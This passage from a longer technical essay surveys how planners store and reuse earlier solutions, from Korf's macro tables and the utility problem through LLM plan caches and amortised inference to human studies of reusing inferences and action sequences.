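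STRIPS still had to search for the right combination, and the test covered only five problems, which the researchers had chosen to show off the method. But STRIPS could not find the 11-step plan without its library. The underlying techniques have also lasted. A blog post, also titled *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describes work presented at the 2026 AAAI conference in which policies learned with two of these techniques beat the state of the art in planning.

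### Korf's macro tables

The STRIPS library depended on which problems the robot had solved, so it reduced search but did not eliminate it. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, set out to build complete libraries, with enough macros to solve every instance of a puzzle without search.

Korf's main example was the eight-puzzle, which has eight numbered tiles and a blank in a three-by-three frame. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the blank. In Korf's solved position, the tiles run clockwise from 1 in the top left corner to 8 in the middle of the left side, with the blank in the centre.

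The macro table has a column for each piece, in the order the solver places them: the blank, then tiles 1 to 6. It has a row for each position a piece could be in. Each cell holds a sequence of moves that takes that piece from that position to its home. The sequence may disturb earlier pieces as long as it returns them to their homes by the end, and it may leave later pieces anywhere.

To solve the puzzle, the program finds the blank, looks in the first column at the row for its position, and makes the moves in that cell. Then it finds tile 1 and does the same in the second column, and so on. One of Korf's examples goes like this:

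| Piece | Where the program finds it | Moves in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | bottom right | 2 |
| Tile 1 | top middle | 4 |
| Tile 2 | bottom left | 10 |
| Tile 3 | already home | 0 |
| Tile 4 | already home | 0 |
| Tile 5 | bottom left | 12 |
| Tile 6 | bottom left | 4 |

After these 32 moves, tiles 7 and 8 must also be in place, because no other arrangement can be reached. The macro in the cell for tile 1 shows how a macro restores what it disturbs. Its four moves slide one tile right, one down, one left and one up. The third move puts tile 1 in its goal position, and the fourth returns the blank to the centre.

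The table is small because its size depends on the sum of the possible positions for each piece, not the product. The blank can be in nine positions, which leaves eight for tile 1, seven for tile 2 and so on, down to three for tile 6. Multiplying these numbers gives the 181,440 solvable arrangements of the puzzle. Adding them gives 42 cells, and seven of these are empty because the piece is already in place. The other 35 cells each hold a macro, and together these macros solve every solvable arrangement. Korf built similar tables for larger puzzles.

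| Puzzle | Arrangements | Stored macros | Average solution (moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-puzzle | 181,440 | 35 | 39.78 |
| Fifteen-puzzle | about 10 trillion | 119 | 139.40 |
| Rubik's Cube, 2×2×2 | 3,674,160 | 75 | 27.00 |
| Rubik's Cube, 3×3×3 | about 4 × 10^19 | 238 | 86.38 |

Rubik's Cube was the most impressive case because the other general methods of the time failed on it. Placing one piece usually means moving pieces that are already in place, so a solver can't finish one subgoal and leave it alone. Korf also tested four heuristics for estimating how close a 2×2×2 cube was to being solved, such as counting the pieces in the right place. None of them identified a group of positions that was on average even one move closer to the solution than a typical position.

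The program has to search to fill the tables, but only once. It starts from the solved puzzle, tries sequences of moves, and puts each useful sequence in the cell where it belongs. For the full cube, it halved the depth of the search by finding pairs of short sequences that move the first few pieces in the same way, so that doing one and then undoing the other leaves those pieces where they were. It filled the last seven cells by combining macros it already had. The whole process took less than 15 minutes on a computer of the early 1980s. Korf showed that, in general, learning the entire table takes about as long as solving a single instance by ordinary search with the same subgoals.

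A program can also learn macros from examples. Tadepalli and Natarajan proved conditions under which random problems and their solutions are enough, and they tested the approach on the eight-puzzle. Learning from examples is closer to how a neural network would have to acquire its store of action sequences.

Solutions built from the tables are longer than necessary. In *A Program That Learns to Solve Rubik's Cube* (1982), Korf gives the average shortest solution to the eight-puzzle as 22 moves, a little over half as many as the table needs. For the full cube, later researchers proved that 20 moves are always enough. The extra moves come from returning every placed piece to its home before starting on the next. People also seem to use more moves than necessary. Ten people who could solve the cube averaged 125 moves, and ten in an earlier study of the eight-puzzle averaged 38.

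The intermediate states can be arbitrary. Korf's thesis, *Learning to Solve Problems by Searching for Macro-Operators* (1983), includes a table for the 2×2×2 cube based on intermediate states that Korf chose at random, and the table still solves the puzzle efficiently. The structure of the cube's moves matters more than the choice of intermediate states, whereas on a road map, badly placed hubs make stored routes much less useful.

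A macro table leads to only one goal, the solved position, but a program can use it to reach any other goal if every move can be undone. The program finds one sequence from the start to the solved position and another from the desired goal to the solved position. It then performs the first sequence, followed by the second in reverse. This applies the joining rule with the solved position as the only hub, and it roughly doubles the length of the solution.

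### When a table needs no search

Macro tables work because the macro in each cell doesn't depend on where the later pieces are. A macro for tile 3 has to work wherever tiles 4 to 8 are. Otherwise, the table would need a separate macro for each arrangement of them. A property that Korf called serial decomposability guarantees this independence.

Describe a state by a list of variables *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ, such as the positions of the pieces, in the order in which the solver will deal with them. An action *f* is serially decomposable if its effect on each variable depends only on that variable and the earlier ones:

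*f*(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) = ( *f*₁(*s*₁), *f*₂(*s*₁, *s*₂), …, *f*ₙ(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) )

Korf proved that a macro table exists whenever all the actions have this property and every state is solvable. The cell for piece *i* in position *j* can hold any sequence of actions that solves a state in which the earlier pieces are home and piece *i* is in position *j*. Such a sequence exists because every state is solvable. Its effect on the first *i* pieces doesn't depend on the later pieces, so it also brings piece *i* home in every other state of this kind and leaves the earlier pieces in place.

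Rubik's Cube has an even stronger property. A twist's effect on a piece depends only on that piece's own position and orientation, so the solver can place the pieces in any order. In the eight-puzzle, a tile can move only if the blank is next to it, so the solver has to place the blank first. In the Tower of Hanoi, a disc can move only if no smaller disc is in the way, so the solver has to work from the smallest disc to the largest.

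The property also depends on how the program describes the problem. An equally natural-looking description of the eight-puzzle uses the squares as variables instead of the tiles, and records which tile each square contains. No order works for these variables, so a macro table is impossible. The same difficulty could arise in a neural network, which has to learn its own representation of states.

### Lights Out

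The electronic puzzle Lights Out is an even better case for stored solutions. It can be played on a board with four rows and five columns of buttons, each containing a light. Pressing a button toggles its own light and those directly above, below, left and right of it. The usual goal is to turn every light off, but any pattern could be the goal.

The order of the presses doesn't matter, because whether a light ends up on or off depends only on whether it has switched an odd or even number of times. For the same reason, pressing a button twice is the same as not pressing it. A solution is therefore a set of buttons. There are 2^20 (about a million) possible sets, and the same number of possible light patterns.

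The method requires that, for each light, some set of presses switches only that light. To see that this holds on this board, suppose a set of presses changes nothing. Its top-row presses determine its second-row presses, which must cancel any changes to the lights above them. The third and fourth rows follow in the same way. This leaves 32 possibilities, one for each choice of top-row buttons, and only the empty choice also leaves the bottom row of lights unchanged. The empty set is therefore the only one that changes nothing, so no two sets have the same effect. Since there are as many sets as patterns of change, exactly one set produces each pattern.

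This set switches only the light in the top left corner:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | | press | press | press | |
| Row 2 | | | press | | press |
| Row 3 | | | | press | press |
| Row 4 | | | | | press |

The light in the third column of the top row, for example, switches four times, once for its own button and once each for the buttons to its left, to its right and below it, so it ends up as it began. The corner light switches only once, when the player presses the button to its right.

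A program that stores one such set for each of the 20 lights can get from any pattern to any other. It compares the start with the goal, takes the stored set for each light that differs, and combines them, dropping any button that appears an even number of times. For example, the set for the corner light has eight presses and the set for the light to its right has nine. The two sets share four buttons, which cancel out, so switching both lights takes 8 + 9 − (2 × 4) = 9 presses.

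In matrix form, let *A* be the 20-by-20 matrix with a 1 wherever a button switches a light and a 0 elsewhere. If *x* lists the presses, the lights change by *Ax*, with all sums taken modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. The argument about the top row shows that *A* is invertible. The presses that lead from a start *s* to a goal *g* are then

*x* = *A*⁻¹(*s* + *g*)

and the 20 stored sets are the columns of *A*⁻¹. They take up 400 bits. A table with an entry for every pair of start and goal would have 2^40 entries, or about 1.1 trillion.

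The five-step argument is strongest here because the program has a complete store, never has to choose an intermediate state, and joins the pieces by simple addition. The solutions are also the shortest possible, because only one set of buttons produces each change. This works because every press is always possible, its effect never depends on the state, and the order doesn't matter. Few other problems have these properties. Driving has none of them, since a driver in Phoenix can't use the leg from Sacramento to Portland until they get to Sacramento. Even on the slightly different standard five-by-five board, *A* isn't invertible, no set of presses switches a corner light on its own, and only a quarter of the patterns are solvable.

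### The utility problem

Without such a structure, a planner has to check which stored sequences apply and then choose among them. Each new sequence adds to this work, so a larger library can make the planner slower, which researchers call the utility problem.

Fikes and colleagues had already worried that a long macro would combine the preconditions of so many actions that the program checking them would be unlikely to finish. They also had STRIPS delete any plan contained in a longer one, which left only two of the five plans from their first series of problems.

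The problem got its name from work on PRODIGY, a planner that learned rules for guiding its own search. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, stated the condition that a learned rule has to meet. Its total benefit must exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. In *Analyzing the Utility Problem*, a chapter of a 1988 book about PRODIGY, Steven Minton explained that the observation behind the project was that learning doesn't always improve a planner's performance. PRODIGY therefore estimated the value of each rule as

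utility = (average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies) − average cost of checking it

Suppose a stored sequence takes 1 millisecond to check, applies once in every 200 checks and saves 100 milliseconds when it does. On average it saves half a millisecond per check, less than the check takes, so the planner would be faster without it.

Macros also give the planner more options at every step. Finkelstein and Markovitch, in *A Selective Macro-learning Algorithm and its Application to the NxN Sliding-Tile Puzzle*, warn that this can severely reduce efficiency. With four possible moves at each step, there are about 17 million sequences of 12 moves. If the planner adds 12 macros of three moves each, and four of them in a row solve the problem, it has to consider only 16^4, or 65,536, sequences. But if none of the macros helps, it has 16 options at each of 12 steps, or about 280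 trillion sequences. Solway and colleagues' criterion penalises unnecessary routines for the same reason.

Researchers found similar problems in Soar, a general architecture for intelligent behaviour that stores what it learns as rules called chunks. When Soar solves a subgoal, it creates a chunk that will produce the same result immediately in similar situations. In 1990, Milind Tambe, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom reported that some chunks took so long to match against the current situation that they slowed Soar down, even though it needed fewer steps. They solved this by restricting the form of the rules so that matching couldn't take so long. In 1993, Robert Doorenbos showed that a better matching algorithm let two systems learn more than 100,000 rules each without slowing down much.

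Another approach is to limit what goes into the library. Finkelstein and Markovitch's program acquires macros selectively, and MACLEARN, a puzzle-solving program by Glenn Iba, filters out redundant ones. *COMPOSER* describes a system that treats utility probabilistically, and compares its criterion for keeping a rule with those of PRODIGY and several other systems.

Korf's tables avoid the problem. The program uses the position of the next piece to look up a single cell, so it never compares alternatives, and a lookup takes no longer in a bigger table. Large libraries therefore slow a planner down when finding the right entry takes a lot of computation, not simply because they are large.

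### Plan caches in AI agents

The trade-off between lookup time and planning time is different for agents that plan with a large language model. Querying the model can take seconds, while looking something up in a small table takes almost no time, so even a mediocre cache can save time overall. In *AgenticCache*, Kim, Wu and Tambe (2026) measured the delay in simulated tasks, such as cooking and moving objects, in which two to five agents work together. Planning queries to the language model took up over 70 percent of the running time.

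Many of these queries had predictable answers. After going to an object and grasping it, for example, GPT-5 agents chose to put it into a container 59.7 percent of the time. AgenticCache stores such pairs of consecutive steps, along with the conditions in which each pair has occurred, such as the number of objects the agent was holding. When an agent finishes a step, it looks up the steps that have followed it before and discards any that don't fit the current conditions. It gives each remaining candidate the score

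score = (times this step has followed the last one) × (share of its appearances as a candidate that the language model confirmed)

and takes the step with the highest score. A step that has followed 30 times but has a confirmation rate of 20 percent scores 6. It loses to a step that has followed 10 times with a rate of 90 percent, which scores 9.

The language model keeps planning in the background. If its plan matches what the agent did, the stored pair gains weight. Otherwise, the pair loses weight and the agent switches to the model's plan. When the cache has no suitable entry, the agent waits for the model.

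Across four benchmarks and three sizes of GPT-5, AgenticCache raised the success rate by 22 percent on average, cut delays by 65 percent and halved the number of tokens used. Kim and colleagues had filled the caches beforehand with steps from one to four training episodes per benchmark, but most of the savings remained when the cache started empty. Without the language model, agents that simply followed the usual patterns performed much worse than GPT-5 agents, because the situation kept changing. For example, a stored step to go and grasp an object fails if another agent has already taken it.

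AgenticCache can chain stored pairs into sequences that have never occurred as a whole, but this is a weak form of composition. An agent searches the cache using its last step and its progress so far, but not its goal. The cache therefore returns what usually comes next in tasks of the same kind, and the language model has to supply anything a new goal requires. The savings are good evidence for storing routines but provide little support for the claim that stored solutions can replace a planner.

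*Compositional Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for Extendable Planning* (Yoon, Cho and Ahn, 2025) comes much closer to real joining. It starts with a diffusion planner, a neural network that produces a whole path at once by gradually refining random noise. Such planners have trouble making paths longer than those in their training data. Making one short path after another doesn't solve the problem, because each path may look good locally and still lead to a dead end.

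Yoon and colleagues first had the planner search through combinations of short paths, but the number of combinations grows exponentially in large mazes. Their fastest version, Preplan Composer, does most of the searching in advance. It groups the positions in the training data into clusters and uses the centre of each as a waypoint. It then searches for paths between the waypoints and stores them as a graph. Given a new start and goal, it searches for paths from the start to the waypoints and from the waypoints to the goal, adds these to the graph, and runs a standard shortest-path algorithm.

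The design closely resembles transit-node routing, with a neural network in place of the road map. It composes solutions to new problems, since neither the start nor the goal has to be in the graph beforehand. On a giant maze that required paths about ten times longer than any in training, Preplan Composer succeeded every time. But an ordinary algorithm joins the paths by searching an explicit graph outside the network. The network contributes only the short paths, and it still has to search for the first and last of them at run time. The graph is also specific to one maze, so a new maze would need a new graph.

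### Skill libraries and earlier computation in language models

Some language-model agents write their own macros. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, saves the programs it writes for tasks such as making tools and later retrieves them by their descriptions. Systems for mathematics similarly save and reuse lemmas, small proved results that can form part of a longer proof. In principle, these stored programs and lemmas combine well, because one program or proof can use another.

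Agents may rarely use the solutions stored in their libraries. In *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), Ian Berlot-Attwell, Frank Rudzicz and Xujie Si examined two such systems for mathematics, LEGO-Prover and TroVE. Both were reportedly more accurate with a library, but they very rarely reused anything they had stored. Further experiments suggested that the improvement came mainly from correcting mistakes and from comparing several attempts at the same problem. Higher accuracy with a library is therefore weak evidence of reuse unless someone also counts how often the system uses the library's entries.

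He, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied a less explicit kind of store in *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?*. A language model that has solved several problems in one conversation can still access the results of its earlier computation. The researchers gave three Qwen models conversations of four unrelated problems and compared the answers with those the models gave when asked each problem separately.

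The history sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. It raised the accuracy of the model Qwen3.5-4B on a set of difficult science questions from 63.64 to 75.25 percent, but lowered it on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 60.83 to 40.56 percent. Early mistakes were especially harmful. Across the mathematics tests, when the first answer was wrong, accuracy on later problems was 19.72 percentage points lower than without any history, compared with 0.53 points lower when the first answer was right.

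He and colleagues then built STAIR, which keeps a separate store of the model's internal results from earlier answers and learns how the model should draw on them while it reads a new problem. The model doesn't change, and STAIR adds only 12,288 trained parameters. STAIR raised Qwen3.5-4B's average score on the AIME problems from 40.56 to 52.22 percent. The model still scored higher with no history, at 60.83 percent, but by the fourth problem in a conversation it did better with STAIR.

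In a separate test on the second problem of each conversation, He and colleagues replaced parts of STAIR with substitutes to see whether the stored content mattered.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model with history | 21.67 |
| STAIR | 48.33 |
| Store used in random ways instead of learned ones | 37.22 |
| No store, but the same number of trained parameters | 36.67 |
| Contents shuffled during the test | 33.06 |
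| Contents shuffled during training and the test | 31.67 |

The version without a store gained 15 of STAIR's 26.67 extra points, so more than half the improvement didn't require earlier computation. The store may account for the other 11.67 points, but the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference runs from 2.5 to 20.83. STAIR also doesn't join solutions the way STRIPS or Preplan Composer does. The problems in each conversation were unrelated, and nothing in the store corresponds to an identifiable subproblem that a later answer could use as a step.

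## Amortised inference: a learned function in place of a table

The stores described so far hold separate entries, and a planner can use an entry only if it fits the problem. For example, a table of distances to Seattle from 1,000 towns has no entry for any other town. A neural network trained on the same 1,000 distances, with each town's map position as input, learns a function that can estimate the distance from any town. The estimate is likely to be good for a town surrounded by towns in the training data and poor for one on an island, where the drive includes a ferry.

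Researchers call this approach amortised inference because it spreads the computation spent on training over many later problems. Suppose a search takes 10 seconds per problem, while a network takes a hundredth of a second but needs 100,000 seconds of training first. After about 10,010 problems, the network has saved as much time as its training took, and each later problem saves almost 10 seconds more.

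### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge applied the idea to AI safety in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimiser solves each problem afresh. Given a problem *x*, it looks for the solution *z* with the lowest cost *C*:

*ẑ*(*x*) = argmin over *z* of *C*(*x*, *z*)

"Argmin" means the value that gives the lowest result. For a route planner, *x* is the start and goal, *z* is a route and *C* is its length.

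An amortised optimiser instead learns one function *f* that maps every problem to a solution. Training looks for the weights θ that make the function's answers cheapest on average over the training problems:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of the average over *x* of *C*(*x*, *f*(*x*; θ))

The direct optimiser minimises at run time, whereas the amortised optimiser minimises during training and only has to compute *f*(*x*; θ̂) at run time.

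In Millidge's version, the training data consist of problems with known solutions, and the network learns to reproduce them. The objective becomes

θ̂ = argmin over θ of the average over *x* of *D*(*f*(*x*; θ), *ẑ*(*x*))

where *D* measures how far the network's answer is from the known solution. This turns planning into supervised learning, which researchers know how to do well, but they have to get the solutions from somewhere. If the solutions come from a mediocre planner, the network learns to imitate a mediocre planner.

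With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser finds the best solution, while an amortised one still makes only the best possible prediction from the solutions in its data. In Millidge's chess example, a program that searches the tree of possible moves needs only the rules and enough computation to play arbitrarily well, but a purely amortised player has to learn from millions of games.

Millidge argued that this difference affects safety. A direct optimiser with enough computation can behave nothing like it has in the past, so its safety depends on the goal it optimises. An amortised system is more likely to stay close to what it learned, so its safety also depends on its training data. Millidge expected advanced AI to be a mostly amortised hybrid, like many planners for games and robots, and classed a language model's written-out reasoning as a basic form of direct optimisation.

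In these terms, the five-step argument is that an amortised optimiser can do a direct optimiser's job for new goals. Millidge doubted that a learned function could generalise arbitrarily far from its training data. The argument depends on a more limited kind of generalisation, to new combinations of familiar parts.

### Lookup, joining and interpolation

A planner can reuse earlier work by looking up the answer to an identical problem, by building a known answer into a larger one, or by estimating an answer from similar problems. People often treat these as the same thing because they all reduce the computation needed for the next answer.

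Lookup, or exact memoisation, covers only problems that recur, but it adds no new errors. Joining also covers a new problem that contains a familiar one, although any mistake in the stored part carries over into the whole plan.

A network trained on routes from Los Angeles to many towns in Oregon might interpolate a route to a village between two of them without combining solutions to subproblems. Interpolation works only for problems similar to the training problems, and it can average incompatible solutions. For example, if one good route passes a lake on the east and another passes it on the west, averaging them gives a route through the lake.

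*Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* (Dasgupta, 2019), a thesis on how people and machines reuse inferences, distinguishes the same two sources of error. Reuse can blur together the answers to similar questions, or it can carry errors from one answer into the next.

The distinction also affects what counts as evidence for the five-step argument. A network that reaches a new goal close to its training goals may only be interpolating. A better test uses goals that are far from every training goal but whose routes consist of familiar legs.

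### The amortisation gap

A single function for all problems usually gives worse answers than solving each problem separately. The difference is the amortisation gap:

gap(*x*) = *C*(*x*, *f*(*x*; θ̂)) − *C*(*x*, *ẑ*(*x*))

If the network's route from Los Angeles to Seattle is 1,180 miles long and the best route is 1,140, the gap for that problem is 40 miles.

The gap varies between problems. Suppose a network's only weight is a fixed ratio, which it multiplies by the straight-line distance to estimate driving distance. Roads are 1.2 times as long as the straight line on the plains and twice as long in the mountains. Every trip covers 100 miles in a straight line, so the true distances are 120 and 200 miles. If training minimises the average squared error, the learned ratio is the average of 1.2 and 2, weighted by how often each type of trip occurs.

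| Share of plains trips in training | Learned ratio | Estimate (miles) | Error on the plains | Error in the mountains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 | 128 | 8 too many | 72 too few |
| 50% | 1.60 | 160 | 40 too many | 40 too few |
| 10% | 1.92 | 192 | 72 too many | 8 too few |

The network fits whichever trips are common in training, which makes it less accurate on the rare ones. More training on the same mix of trips wouldn't help, because the network has only one weight to adjust. A second weight that applied only in the mountains would eliminate the error.

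In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), Cremer, Li and Duvenaud measured the gap in real networks. In a variational autoencoder, one network, the encoder, compresses an image into a short code, and another rebuilds the image from the code. Several codes could have produced the same image, so the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes. The exact distribution is complicated, so the encoder approximates it with a simple one, such as a bell curve for each number in the code.

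Write *p* for the exact distribution, *q* for the encoder's answer and *q̂* for the best simple distribution for that particular image. The mismatch between two distributions, called the KL divergence, then splits into two parts:

KL(*q*, *p*) = KL(*q̂*, *p*) + [ KL(*q*, *p*) − KL(*q̂*, *p*) ]

The first term is the approximation gap, which remains because even the best simple distribution is too simple. The term in brackets is the amortisation gap. To measure it, Cremer and colleagues optimised a separate distribution for each image instead of using the encoder's output. They used 1,000 images from each of the two easier datasets and 100 from the hardest. The results are in nats, a unit of information.

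| Images | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap | Share due to amortisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.43 | 1.34 | 48% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 58% |
| Simplified photographs (CIFAR) | 14.75 | 37.47 | 72% |

The amortisation gap grew fastest as the images became harder. The encoder lost accuracy even though it had been trained on these images. A larger encoder cut the gap by 17 percent for digits and 27 percent for clothing.

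Making the network even larger can hurt its performance. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an encoder with too little capacity has a large amortisation gap, while one with too much overfits and does worse on new images. A table, which is perfect on its own entries but useless for anything else, is the extreme case of overfitting. *Amortized Variational Inference* (2022), a review of the field, reports that limiting the encoder's flexibility consistently reduced the total gap on test images.

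Another way to close the gap is to do some of the work at run time. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes methods that use the network's answer as a first guess and then improve it for the particular case. In a route planner, a network could propose a route, and a short search could then look for better roads nearby. This saves less work than using the network alone, because the planner is searching again.

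### Frequent and rare questions

People's judgements of probability show a pattern like the one in the table of driving distances. To judge how likely a hypothesis is, a person has to combine its base rate (how common it is in general) with the evidence in the particular case. In some studies people give too little weight to the base rate, and in others they give too little to the evidence.

In *A theory of learning to infer* (2020), Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues explain both errors by amortisation. They propose that the brain learns a function from questions to probabilities. The function has limited capacity, so it becomes accurate on common questions and less accurate on rare ones.

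Suppose the evidence favours a hypothesis by four to one. If the base rate is 50 percent, the hypothesis is 80 percent likely. With base rates of 45 and 55 percent, the answers are 77 and 83 percent. Someone who has met only problems like these can ignore the base rate, always answer 80 percent and never be far off. But if the base rate is 5 percent, the right answer is 17 percent, and answering 80 percent is wrong by 63 points. Where the base rate varies a lot and the strength of the evidence hardly varies, the easy shortcut is to ignore the evidence instead.

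Dasgupta and colleagues tested the theory by changing the mix of questions that people practised on. As predicted, the mix determined whether people gave too little weight to the base rate or to the evidence. Of the experiments on people, this one has the closest parallel in machine learning, because the theory describes a function of limited capacity fitted to a particular set of training questions. A trained network should have the same weakness on rare goals. But the task involves a single judgement, so it doesn't show whether such a function can join several steps.

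### Building an earlier answer into a larger one

Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, tested something closer to joining stored solutions. They showed 146 online participants a chart of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general at the top had a 50 percent chance of defecting. Every other officer had a 70 percent chance of defecting if their superior defected and a 30 percent chance if their superior stayed loyal.

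In one question, participants learned how two junior officers behaved and answered a question about their captain (the ranks are only for illustration). In a larger question, they learned how the same two juniors and a second captain behaved and answered a question about the general. One way to answer the larger question is to work out what the first captain probably did and then reason upwards from both captains. Half the participants answered the smaller question first, and the other half answered the larger one first.

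If both juniors defected, their captain defected with a probability of 84 percent. If both juniors and the second captain defected, the general defected with a probability of 80 percent. Suppose a participant wrongly put the first captain at 60 percent. If they used this answer to work out the general's probability and calculated correctly from there, the mistake would carry over and they would put the general at 73 percent instead of 80.

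Gershman and Goodman looked for this trace by predicting each participant's answer about the general from their answer about the captain. The predictions correlated with the actual answers among participants who had answered the smaller question first (*r* = 0.28), but not significantly among those who answered it last (*r* = −0.11). Neither group showed a significant correlation for a control question that had the same structure but didn't contain the smaller question.

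A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation between people. The control question makes it less likely that the correlation reflects some people being more confident than others. A second experiment, with 134 participants, measured speed. The analysis covered the 103 who chose the more likely answer to the larger question. Those who had already answered the smaller question had a significantly greater speed advantage on the larger one, compared with the control question.

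These participants were reusing an answer they had worked out moments earlier. A network's weights don't change at run time, so it can do this only if the earlier result is still in its context, as in He and colleagues' tests of language models on several problems in a row. The five-step argument concerns answers learned in training, which the experiment didn't examine. The experiment does show that combining partial answers is a practical way to reason about probabilities, and that errors in the partial answers carry over into the result.

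### What people keep from an earlier answer

In *Remembrance of Inferences Past*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues used a known bias to track reuse. They asked people to imagine a photo containing one object, such as a lamp, and to estimate the chance that the photo also contained an object beginning with a certain letter. Some versions of the question named examples. "A window, a wardrobe, a wine rack, or any other object starting with W" covers the same objects as "any object starting with W", so the estimates should be the same.

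The second question never included examples and covered a larger group, such as objects starting with W or F. Any effect of the examples on the second answer therefore had to carry over from the first question. The researchers recruited 84 people and analysed data from 78, each of whom answered six pairs of questions. Dasgupta's thesis gives the average estimates, in percent.

| Examples in the first question | First answer | Second answer |
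|---|---|---|
| Typical (such as a window) | 59.35 | 58.47 |
| None | 49.67 | 56.83 |
| Unusual (such as a windmill) | 31.42 | 46.38 |

Unusual examples lowered the first estimate by 18 points and the second by 10. Typical examples raised the first estimate by about 10 points but had only a small effect on the second. That effect wasn't significant in a simple comparison, but it was 4.39 points (standard error 1.14) in a regression that allowed for differences between people and objects.

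Dasgupta and colleagues favour the explanation that people estimate such probabilities by imagining possible objects one after another, starting from the examples. Someone who starts from a windmill soon drifts to likelier objects that don't begin with W, and so underestimates how common W objects are.

People might then keep either the whole collection of imagined objects or only the resulting estimate. To test which, the second experiment gave people an extra mental task, which should reduce the number of objects they imagine. If people keep only the estimate, an extra task during the first question should strengthen the inherited bias, because they stop while they are still close to the misleading examples, and one during the second question should make no difference. If people keep the whole collection, an extra task during the first question should weaken the bias, because fewer biased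 objects carry over, and one during the second should strengthen it, because fewer new objects dilute them. The results favoured the view that people keep only the estimate.

A single estimate takes little memory but has fewer uses than a list of imagined objects. The stored chance of a W object helps with a question about W or F objects, since only the F objects need new work. It doesn't help with a question about wooden objects, but the list would. A planner that stores distances instead of routes makes a similar trade-off.

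A third experiment varied how closely the two questions were related, using photos whose named objects tend to appear in similar or different surroundings. The first question affected answers to the second only when the two were related, so people must have some way of judging when an old answer is relevant. The researchers measured relatedness by comparing the full probability distributions for the two photos. People could not do this in their heads without first solving the problem that reuse is meant to avoid. We don't yet know how they judge relatedness with so little computation, and a network that stores part-answers needs a method that is equally efficient.

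### Reusing action sequences

Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015), in *Interplay of approximate planning strategies*, studied reuse in planning itself. Participants moved between six states, and each move won or lost points. Most amounts were small, but three moves lost 70 points and one, from state 1 to state 2, won 140. On each trial, participants started in a random state and planned three to five moves to get the highest total.

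Nobody told the participants how to plan. The researchers fitted computational models to their choices to find out which strategies explained them. *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time* (Daniel, Schuck and Niv, 2015), a commentary on the study, describes evidence for three strategies. People pruned, meaning they largely ignored whatever came after a big loss. They split the problem into shorter stretches, most of which ended with the 140-point move. They also memoised stretches they had used before.

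One five-move problem shows how people can miss the best solution by using these shortcuts. From state 5, the best sequence is 5–1–2–5–1–2. It uses the 140-point move twice and loses 210 points on the other three moves, for a total of 70. Someone who prunes will rarely find it, because it begins with a big loss. Still, the sequence participants chose most often was the second best, earning 60 points with much less planning.

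The evidence for memory comes from differences between people. Everyone faced the same six states, so computing each route from scratch would not explain personal favourites. Huys and colleagues found that participants came to favour particular sequences, and Daniel and colleagues note that these depended on each person's early experience with the task. Éltető and Dayan (2023) report in *Habits of Mind* that participants also became more likely to repeat old sequences as the task went on, even when these weren't the best.

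The participants still searched part of the way through a stretch, then filled in the rest with whichever next move looked best. When they had no useful stretch from their current state, they tended to move one step and plan from there. They divided the problem in a way that was close to the best possible for saving computation, but the task made this easy because the 140-point move was an obvious subgoal. Daniel and colleagues question whether people would divide a problem so well without such a cue, though the experiments on bottlenecks suggest that they sometimes can.

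Two other studies help explain how stored and computed steps fit together. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, found that people combine actions into sequences that they run through without checking the states in between. A model in which people evaluated whole sequences as well as single actions explained their choices better than one without sequences. These sequences are much like macro-operators, with the same risk that something changes halfway through. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, found that people search a few steps ahead, or fewer under time pressure, and then rely on remembered values for later steps.

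Model fitting of this kind can separate strategies that lead to different choices, but it can't identify the mechanism that produces those choices. A network that made the same choices as these participants might be storing sequences, or it might have learned a general preference for ending on the 140-point move. With a network, researchers can inspect its internals or change individual weights to find out which.

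### Habits inside a tree search

Éltető and Dayan built a planner that uses its own past sequences. It starts from Monte Carlo tree search, a method that grows a tree of possible action sequences. The search estimates how good each new branch is by finishing the problem with random actions, and it returns more often to branches that do well. Éltető and Dayan added a second program that learns which actions tend to follow which in the planner's earlier solutions. The search then scores each action as

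score = wins / tries + √(ln *N* / tries) + 5 × *p*

where *N* is the number of simulations run from the current point and *p* is the probability of the action given the actions before it. The square root favours actions that the search has rarely tried, and the last term favours habits.

Suppose two actions have each won 4 of 10 tries and *N* is 20. Without the habit term, both score 0.95. If habit gives one a probability of 60 percent and the other 10 percent, they score 3.95 and 1.45, and the search picks the action that habit favours. With this setting, a difference of 20 percentage points in *p* changes the score as much as the difference between always winning and never winning.

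The planner can also choose several actions at once, as a chunk. It builds a chunk by adding the next action for as long as that action is predictable enough. Choosing a chunk skips the branches between its actions. The single actions remain available in case the chunk doesn't fit.

The test was a puzzle in which the planner fills a silhouette with four blocks from a set of seven. In some silhouettes, two or three blocks always appeared together in the same arrangement. The planner practised on 19 puzzles with a budget of 50 nodes (points in the search tree) per puzzle, which was enough for nearly perfect results with or without habits. Éltető and Dayan then cut the budget to 12, 8, 5 and finally one node, and repeated the experiment 32 times for each group size.

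On silhouettes that contained the familiar group, the planner with both habit scores and chunks did best with the smaller budgets, and ordinary tree search did worse. A chunk of three blocks reduced a four-step puzzle to two steps. On silhouettes without the group, habits made no significant difference, and every version got worse as the budget shrank.

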